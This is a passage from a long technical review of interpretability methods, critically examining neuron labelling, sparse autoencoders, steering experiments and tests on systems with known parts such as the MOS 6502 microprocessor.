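The threshold of 0.04 is low. If the two areas are the same size, only about 8% of the marked area shows the concept at that IoU. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this and notes that the best units illustrated in the original article reached at most 0.30. But the scores are low partly because of the scoring rule, under which a unit marks only 0.5% of the total area. If a concept covers 5% of the total area, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even if every marked point is correct.

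Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. The researchers also mixed the layer's units by a random rotation, which preserves all the information but changes what each unit measures. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. In this network, at least, single units matched concepts far better than random combinations of units did.

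Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model.

1. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and found the five that activated each neuron most strongly, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023).
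2. They converted the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and gave them to GPT-4 with the excerpts. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what activated the neuron (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes this step).
3. They gave GPT-4 only the explanation and had it predict the neuron's activation on every token of ten excerpts, five with strong activations and five chosen at random.
4. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

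*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that explanations for more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the average score was 0.15. In a summary of the work, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. It also warned that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation rather than a mechanism.

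### Explanations that are too broad

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the phrases that fitted its explanation, and 50% of the phrases it responded to fitted the explanation. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence, but did respond in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Accuracy on this test was almost uncorrelated with GPT-4's score (−0.1), although the 300 scores lay in a narrow range, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

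An inaccurate label can score well partly because of how the excerpts are chosen. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The "2001" part is wrong, but it can lower the score only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found the same weakness in an image network. When researchers added wrong labels to the correct ones, an ordinary correlation score fell in at least 99% of cases. A correlation calculated only on random inputs and those that activated the neuron most fell in about half of cases. The weakness therefore comes mainly from the choice of inputs rather than the use of correlation.

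Chen (2026) showed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* how much of the score can come from the excerpts alone. OpenAI's files list each neuron's strongest excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity in the first five excerpts and none in the rest reached a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's predictions reached 0.160. The rule uses no explanation, though Chen devised it after seeing the data, which gave it an advantage. The explanations may still be informative. For 49 features from a sparse autoencoder, Chen built test passages without clues from position, and one scoring model reached 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

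Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect what the model writes. If a neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. In most of their tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated closely with the relevant words had a much larger effect. The activations therefore contained useful information about which neurons mattered, but the explanations had lost most of it. The effects still required hundreds of neurons, and no single neuron changed the model's behaviour in any task.

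### Labelling methods in 2026

Many newer methods still start with the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, but add a way to detect wrong labels. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) compares the top images with similar ones that activate the neuron only weakly. If the top images all show dogs on grass, for example, a picture of an empty lawn can help show whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) tests the proposed concept in a separate stage, while *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to revise labels repeatedly. For language models, *ADAG* (2026) separately describes the text that activates a neuron and the next words that the neuron makes more or less likely.

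Some researchers no longer expect one label to be enough to describe a neuron. *DUNE* (2026) divides each neuron into subunits that respond to narrower patterns. In one of its examples, a neuron in a small Gemma model responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its label scored 0.93.

### One BERT neuron with three meanings

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can share an obvious theme that disappears when the dataset changes. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes such a neuron, number 221 in BERT's last layer. Each of three datasets suggested a different and convincing label for it. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described someone taking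 out or handling an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

The effect extended beyond this neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues took sets of ten sentences from a pool of 624,712, drawn from four datasets, and had two annotators look for a pattern in each set. The annotators did not know whether a set contained the sentences with the highest activation for a neuron, those with the highest activation for a random direction, or a random selection.

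| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random selection | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, unlike in the rotation test on AlexNet. Finding a theme in a BERT neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special.

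This happens because of the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT's last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, or a point in 768-dimensional space, and a neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences in a dataset that activate a neuron most strongly lie at the edge of that dataset's region, often close to each other, so they tend to share a subject even if the axis does not measure it.

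An invented example with two dimensions shows how this happens. The neuron's activation is the first coordinate.

| Dataset | Subject of the sentences | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | Songs | 5 | 8 |
| Quora | Cooking | 2 | 9 |
| Wikipedia | Dated events | 5 | 1 |
| Wikipedia | Rivers | 3 | 2 |

A researcher with only the Quora data would call this a song neuron, and one with only the Wikipedia data would call it a neuron for dated events. Both subjects produce the same activation, so it can't be used to distinguish them. They differ along a coordinate that the neuron does not measure.

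Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. A simple classifier could tell which of the four datasets a sentence came from by its position, and top sentences with a recognisable pattern were more tightly clustered than those without one.

They also found some consistent meanings by looking beyond the top ten sentences. They sorted each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common across the groups. This would happen by chance for one neuron–word pair in 60 in a single dataset, and for about one in 13 million in all four if the datasets were independent. It actually happened in all four for about one pair in 53 (1.9%). The words with the most such trends included "can", "is" and "was". The neurons may therefore track something about grammar or style more reliably than the subjects that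 stand out in their top sentences.

### Stability across datasets and activation levels

A label can be stable when researchers resample one dataset and still fail on another. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew 100 random resamples from the images used to label an image network. Network Dissection's labels changed less between resamples than those of a later method, CLIP-Dissect. Resampling shows whether a label depends on a few particular images, but it would not have exposed the problem with neuron 221, because every resample would still contain only Quora questions.

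Studies of "hallucination neurons", whose activity is supposed to signal that a model's answer is false, use different datasets. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) selected such neurons in Gemma 3 4B separately for three sets of questions, and no neuron was selected for all three. Yet a classifier trained on one set could also detect hallucinations in the others.

The selected neurons may vary even when the data stay the same. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) retrained its classifiers with different random seeds. The selections had an average intersection over union of 0.467, so two selections of 100 neurons would typically share about 64. A likely reason is that many neurons carry overlapping information, and a method that favours short lists chooses among them almost arbitrarily.

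*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small share of its effect on the output. A label based on the top inputs could therefore be accurate for those inputs and still miss most of the neuron's effect, including the effect of its moderate activations.

### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Brain-imaging researchers use the term "circular analysis" for selecting voxels because they show an effect and then measuring that effect in the same data. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Edward Vul and colleagues, which found that such analyses produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. The same error is easy to make with a model's neurons because there are so many to choose from.

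A common measure of selectivity is d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / s, where m₁ is a neuron's average activation on inputs that contain the concept, m₀ is its average on other inputs and s is the spread within each group. Suppose 10,000 neurons have no preference, and a researcher tests each on eight sentences about Paris and eight about other things. Noise alone gives the measured d′ a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the highest d′ among the 10,000 will be about 1.9, even though that neuron's d′ will average zero on new sentences.

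Wu and colleagues measured the effect of this error in their audit of 17 language models. In one representative model, neurons selected for particular concepts had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to select them and about 2 on held-out data. If the activations follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages would classify 99.9% of inputs correctly at a d′ of 6, but only 84% at a d′ of 2. A held-out d′ of 2 still shows a substantial preference, but for several concepts the held-out d′ was lower than the researchers obtained with pseudo-concepts.

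Choosing the best label from a long list creates the same bias. Yan and colleagues calculated how large it can be. If a researcher picks the most accurate of |C| candidate labels on n inputs, then with probability 1 − δ its true accuracy is at most 2r below that of the best candidate, where

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, so the chosen label is at most 4.6 percentage points worse than the best one. If the researcher instead scores labels by the share of a concept's images that activate the neuron, n counts only the images that show the concept. For a concept in ten of the 10,000 images, r is 0.73, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. With either score, the guarantee applies only to new images from the same source as the original 10,000.

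Held-out data also cannot correct a selection rule that excludes some kinds of neurons. Wu and colleagues recorded neurons while models read the numbers from 1 to 40, to find out whether a neuron's activation rises or falls steadily with the number or peaks at a particular number. None of the neurons they selected by linear correlation with the number peaked in the middle of the range. When they instead ranked neurons by how well a curve predicted activation on held-out numbers, up to 43% of the top 30 peaked there, depending on the model.

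The reason is clear from two invented neurons:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady neuron | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Peaked neuron | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second neuron responds to number just as regularly, but a linear ranking puts it last. A researcher could use this ranking to select steady neurons, confirm them on held-out numbers, and wrongly conclude that the model has no other kind.

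Wu and colleagues then checked whether the peaked neurons respond to quantity or only to certain digits. They compared each neuron's responses to numerals ("17") with its responses to words ("seventeen"). In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two sets of responses had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The label "number neuron" is therefore partly justified in those models. The evidence was weaker in most of the Qwen models.

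### From activity back to the concept

Reverse inference means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is using a particular mental function. This conclusion can be wrong because no region is active for one function alone. Activity in area FG4, for example, may come from its face, body or word region. Méloux and colleagues cite Russell Poldrack's 2006 discussion of this problem.

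The inference needs Bayes' theorem. If C means that the concept is present and A that the neuron is active, then

P(C | A) = P(A | C) P(C) / [P(A | C) P(C) + P(A | not C) P(not C)].

Labelling studies usually report P(A | C), the share of inputs containing the concept (C) that activate the neuron (A). Inferring from the neuron's activity that the concept is present requires P(C | A), which also depends on how common the concept is and how often the neuron responds to inputs without it.

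*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested labels for 64 neurons on images from Google and confirmed 32 of them because at least 80% of the matching images activated the neuron. The neuron with the confirmed label "snowy_mountain" was active for 95% of the matching images and for 52.57% of the others.

| Share of images that show a snowy mountain | Probability of a snowy mountain when the neuron is active |
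|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 1% | 1.8% |

For the last row, the calculation is 0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.5257 × 0.99) = 0.018. The neuron responds more often to snowy mountains than to other inputs, but when it is active, the probability that a snowy mountain is present rises only from 0.01 to 0.018.

A much more selective neuron can have the same problem if its concept is rare. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept found in one input in 1,000, with a neuron that was active for 90% of those inputs and about 5% of the rest. Only 1.8% of the inputs that activated the neuron contained the concept. The label would still count as 95% accurate, because on most inputs the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive.

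### When a label is well supported

A label is well supported if it predicts the neuron's activity on data from a different source, including inputs that nearly fit the label, and if changing the neuron alters the output in the way the label implies. An example from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) comes close to this standard. The network was trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, without any labels for objects, yet one unit responded to aeroplanes. On ImageNet, a separate image collection, a simple threshold on this unit distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where 50% is chance.

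Even this unit would be a poor aeroplane detector. Aeroplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If all classes are equally common and the unit is right 85.6% of the time for both aeroplanes and other objects, only about 1.2% of the images that activate it above the threshold will show an aeroplane. The label is good evidence of what the unit responds to most strongly, but not of what is in a particular image.

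The team also tested whether the network uses such units. They ranked the 512 units of one layer by how much removing each one impaired recognition of ski resorts in the training images, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on held-out images. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) |
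|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units lowered accuracy across all 365 scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the damage was specific. In a network that generates pictures of churches, removing 20 tree units reduced the area covered by trees by more than half, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden.

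The best examples in language models also involve groups of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group of six neurons in six different layers makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Without them, the model's most likely continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial".

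Shilov and colleagues tested the six neurons on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. When they instead kept these six and four others that matter for many kinds of prompt, and removed the remaining 86,006 neurons in those layers, the divergence was only 0.053. Within those layers, the six neurons are therefore necessary and nearly sufficient, though the rest of the model was still working normally.

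Removing any one of the six did almost no damage because the others compensated. This may help explain another result from the audit by Wu and colleagues. When they clamped the activation of a highly concept-selective neuron at a set value, the model's output deteriorated but did not shift toward the concept. This is good evidence that such a neuron does not work as a switch for its concept, but the neuron may still contribute to the concept as part of a group.

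In these strongest cases, researchers chose the neurons by their effect on the output as well as by their top inputs. These groups also account for only part of what a language model does. Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of held-out prompts, and of at least twelve layers for 3.3%. For the remaining prompts, their search may have missed the relevant groups, or the computation may be spread over too many neurons for a small group to account for.

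## Directions found without labels: sparse autoencoders and steering

Many neurons in a language model may lack a single clear meaning because the model stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, an arrangement they call superposition. If large models do the same, a single neuron will often respond to several unrelated features, and researchers will need to look for directions rather than individual neurons.

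### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose it nevertheless stores three features: French text along (1, 0), dates along (−0.6, 0.8) and computer code along (−0.6, −0.8). The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature back, a later layer uses that feature's direction as weights for the two units and replaces a negative total with zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the two steps as

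x = Wf and f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where f lists the features, the columns of W are their directions, b is an adjustable offset (zero in this example) and ReLU is the replacement of negative numbers with zero.

| Features present | Activation | French reading | Date reading | Code reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dates | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
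| French and dates | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All three | (−0.2, 0) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The later layer recovers each feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When French and dates occur together, it detects the right features but at less than half their strength, and when all three features occur, it does not detect French at all. The arrangement therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more will occur together in about 0.7% of inputs. Naming single units fails here because, as the table shows, the first unit changes with all three features and the second with two.

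Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

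Elhage and colleagues warn that it is unclear how far these results apply to real networks. They consider three definitions of a feature and adopt one only provisionally. Without an agreed definition, researchers cannot say what a complete list of a model's features would contain, so they cannot check a method against one.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these overlapping directions from the model's activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give its standard form:

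- encoder: z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
- decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
- loss: L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ|zᵢ|

Here h is the model's activation, z lists the strength of each SAE feature, and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. The function σ sets weak or negative values to zero. The first part of the loss measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the SAE for using many features or large values. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

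Suppose training has already found the directions for French, dates and code, and the encoder and decoder both use them. The encoder's offsets are −0.1, the decoder has none, and α is 0.1. The activation is (−1.2, 1.6), which is the date direction at strength 2.

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by the three directions and gets −1.2, 2 and −0.56. With the offsets, these become −1.3, 1.9 and −0.66.
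2. The function σ removes the negative values, so z = (0, 1.9, 0).
3. The decoder multiplies the date direction by 1.9 and gets (−1.14, 1.52).
4. The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01 and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19, for a total loss of 0.20.

The values z = (1.2, 3, 1) would reproduce the activation exactly, but they would wrongly indicate that the text also contained French and code. Their penalty is 0.52, so the single feature gives a lower total loss. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values. The main SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time.

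### Names for numbered directions

An SAE returns numbered directions, and researchers usually have a language model name them the same way it names neurons. SAE features tend to respond to a narrower range of inputs than neurons do, which should make them easier to name, but each name still depends on a sample of the passages that activate the feature.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and matched their features by direction. In one moderately similar pair, one feature's label was about medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code. They also compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied samples produced better description scores in 79% of comparisons, but generally worse reconstructions.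 An SAE can therefore have more convincing labels and still represent the model less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues found high description scores even for SAEs trained on a random network.

### Retraining from another seed

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If an SAE recovered a unique set of features from the model, the seed would not matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed.

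They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees. This threshold is far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15.

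In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two SAEs with 32,768 features each had 42% of their features in common. In Llama 3 8B, the SAEs had about 131,000 features each and shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a single run misses features that researchers would consider meaningful. For example, one unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

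Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other 95, matching features by decoder direction alone. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares three types of SAE with similar numbers of active features. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

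| Type of SAE | Variation in activations reconstructed | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable type of SAE was also the least accurate at reconstruction, so researchers can't choose an SAE by repeatability alone. The share of unstable TopK features fell with more training but was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

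The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing four times as many of them did less damage to the model's predictions. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space each time. Similarly, two surveyors could lay grids over one field at different angles, and either grid would describe every point. If the features work this way, the region would be a real property of the model, and the particular directions within it would be an accident of training. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data, but they do not claim that it explains every unstable feature.

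The amount of training data also affects repeatability. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Even the smallest SAE reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE's features have stabilized.

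Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace part of the problem to the encoder, which estimates all the strengths in a single step. In the three-feature example, French and dates together give the activation (0.4, 0.8), and the encoder estimates each strength as 0.4. Searching for the best combination instead shows that the activation is exactly 1 × French + 1 × dates. Choi and colleagues run this search for every activation during training, which takes more computation. Their method's agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for the directions and 35.9% higher for the strengths than the average of six SAE types. In artificial data with known features, methods whose results agreed better across seeds were also more accurate.

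### Why two runs are not like two brains

Two SAEs trained on the same activations describe the same model, so only the measuring tool differs. Functional regions also vary in position from one person to the next, but if the face region lies further back in one person than in another, both maps can be correct because the brains differ. Disagreement between SAEs is more like that among the four anatomists who drew different borders on the same stained sections, or the 70 teams who reached different conclusions from the same scans.

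Combining SAE runs can remove the effects of chance in training without mixing different models, because they all analyze the same model, whereas averaging across people can blur their regions. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. Its features were more stable than those of an ordinary SAE, and it reconstructed the activations about as well. But pooling would not correct an error common to all the runs, such as a wrong assumption about how the model stores features.

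### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers can test whether SAEs help with a practical task without settling which features are real. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two tasks in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. One was detecting whether a text contained a concept, and the other was steering, which means changing the model's activations so that it writes about the concept.

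AxBench took 500 concepts for each layer from the published labels of SAE features and used a language model to write examples. The simplest rival method found a direction for each concept by subtracting the average activation on 72 texts without the concept from the average on 72 texts with it. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

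| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
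| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from choosing features by their labels, since choosing them with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But this gives up the SAEs' main advantage, which is that they need no labelled examples, and it did hardly better than counting words. The success of word counts also suggests that many of the test concepts could be detected largely from vocabulary. Choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering.

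Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as identifying front-page headlines or an athlete's sport. They trained the probes on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes, and compared them with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the standard methods slightly lowered average test performance, although SAE probes were chosen for 14 datasets.

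SAEs gave no improvement on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. They did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong or the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. SAEs had seemed more likely to help in these conditions, because a few meaningful features might keep a probe from learning irrelevant details. The probes on raw activations did have one advantage, since an SAE discards whatever it fails to reconstruct.

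Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the SAEs' steering record in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the published labels with tags that users gave their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 SAE features that best matched a tag, meaning they were active mainly in posts with that tag, such as "baseball", and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With the labels from several forums, steering scored about as high as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but still below prompting.

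This is consistent with the earlier result, because *AxBench* sampled from the published labels while Jørgensen and Hansen selected the most promising features. When they steered with 100 random features and the published labels, their scores were about as poor as those in *AxBench*. Their selected features steered better than random ones even with the published labels, so the improvement came partly from better features and partly from better labels. Their experiment concerns steering and does not affect the finding that SAEs add little to ordinary probes.

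### Finding what nobody labelled

A researcher can look through an SAE's features for something unexpected, whereas all the successful rival methods start with a concept that someone has already thought of. Choi and colleagues list several uses for this, including auditing models and datasets for hidden biases and searching medical data for candidate factors. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work in which SAE features helped remove a bias from a classifier, and other work in which they revealed undesirable features in a model trained to predict people's preferences. They note that each of these studies examined a single example. In their own tests, simple methods were about as good as SAEs at exposing faulty datasets.

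Instability between seeds matters less for this kind of search than for a complete inventory of features. A researcher who finds an interesting feature in one run can collect labelled examples and test it with other methods. But a feature's absence from the SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that a full list of features might let researchers verify that a model will never lie. One SAE cannot supply such a list, since about a third of the features in each Pythia SAE were missing from eight others.

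### Steering as a causal check

If a direction represents French, strengthening it should make the model write French. In the method that Jørgensen and Hansen use, researchers first calculate the SAE's error, e = h − ĥ. They then set one feature to a chosen value s, decode the result and add the error back. The other terms cancel, which leaves

h′ = h + (s − z_f) d_f,

where z_f is the feature's original strength and d_f its direction. Setting a feature therefore moves the activation along a single direction.

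Setting one feature can still change others. In the worked example, the activation (−1.2, 1.6) represented a date, and the French feature was 0. Setting the French feature to 3 moves the activation to (1.8, 1.6). A later layer's reading for French would then be 1.8, but its reading for dates would fall from 2 to 0.2 because the two directions overlap. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore call steering "controlled damage".

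They still consider successful steering good confirmation of a label. The label of neuron 221 in BERT changed with the dataset, whereas steering tests an effect on the model's output. This is a fair argument against labels that rest only on a few striking passages. But the size of a steering effect also depends on the experimenter's choices, as Wu and colleagues showed in their audit of 17 models.

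They built directions for concepts such as Paris from labelled sentences, without an SAE. They subtracted the average activation for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about the concept, and added the resulting direction, d, to the model's activations. When they added the same multiple of d at the same relative layer in every model, the effect grew steadily across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so steerability seemed to emerge with size.

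The same multiple was not the same intervention, however. The length of d ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the activation, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues therefore rescaled the push to a fixed fraction c of the activation's length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖ d/‖d‖.

They chose c and the layer using some of their 24 concepts and tested these choices on the others. They also replaced their first measurement, which was only the probability of a target word's first token, with a measurement of how much the direction favoured words for its own concept, such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", over words for a control concept, such as Tokyo. A concept passed if its direction had this effect, the control direction reversed it and random directions did not produce it.

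With a fixed strength and a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the share of concepts that passed jumped between 25% and 88% across model sizes. With settings chosen on held-out concepts, the share was 71% to 100%, and every model did best at a layer about 80% of the way through. The significant rise with size disappeared when Wu and colleagues corrected any one of three choices: the units, the measurement, or the fixed layer and strength. Steering still had a significant effect at every size tested, up to 72 billion parameters.

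A moderate increase with size is still possible. The estimated effect grew by 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The largest of the five models is about 4.5 doublings above the smallest, so the upper limit would mean a total increase of about 3.3, compared with average effects of 6.9 to 17.2 in the individual models. The models also came from separate training runs, so they may differ in more than size.

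### What successful steering establishes

These controls show that pushing the activations along a direction makes particular words more likely, while a random push of the same size does not. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and the same audit found no such evidence for single neurons. But the effect may be less specific than the label. The target words for Paris also included "France" and "French", so a direction for France could have passed the test. Some of the sentences used to construct the direction also contained the concept's name, and Wu and colleagues suggest repeating the test without the names.

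Steering also cannot show that a direction is the only correct one. Suppose two SAE runs produce features with a cosine similarity of 0.7. Moving the activation 1.43 units along the second feature's direction also moves it about 1 unit along the first's, since 1.43 × 0.7 ≈ 1. If the remaining movement, perpendicular to the first direction, has little effect, both features will steer the model, and we cannot tell from the experiment which one the model actually uses.

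A direction that steers well isn't necessarily the best one for detecting the concept. In *AxBench*, the linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst methods for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen are therefore too optimistic in suggesting that steering can confirm the "ground truth" label of a feature. Steering tests what the model does when someone strengthens the direction, which may differ from what activates the direction in ordinary text.

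To show that the model normally relies on a direction, researchers would need to remove it while the model processes ordinary text and check that the model loses the ability named in the label. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features made GPT-2 worse at predicting the next token, so the model does use information those features carry. But they removed random groups of features and measured general performance, so they didn't test the labels of individual features.

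## Systems whose parts are known in advance: a microprocessor and purpose-built networks

For neural networks, the nearest substitute for histology is to test a method on a system that someone designed, whose parts have known functions. Researchers can then count the method's errors instead of judging whether its results look plausible. Neuroscientists tried this with a microprocessor before interpretability researchers began building networks for the purpose.

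### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in the Atari games console. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). The engineers' simulation of the chip was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which Jonas and Kording treated as three behaviours.

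They first imitated a lesion study. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still produced its first image. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

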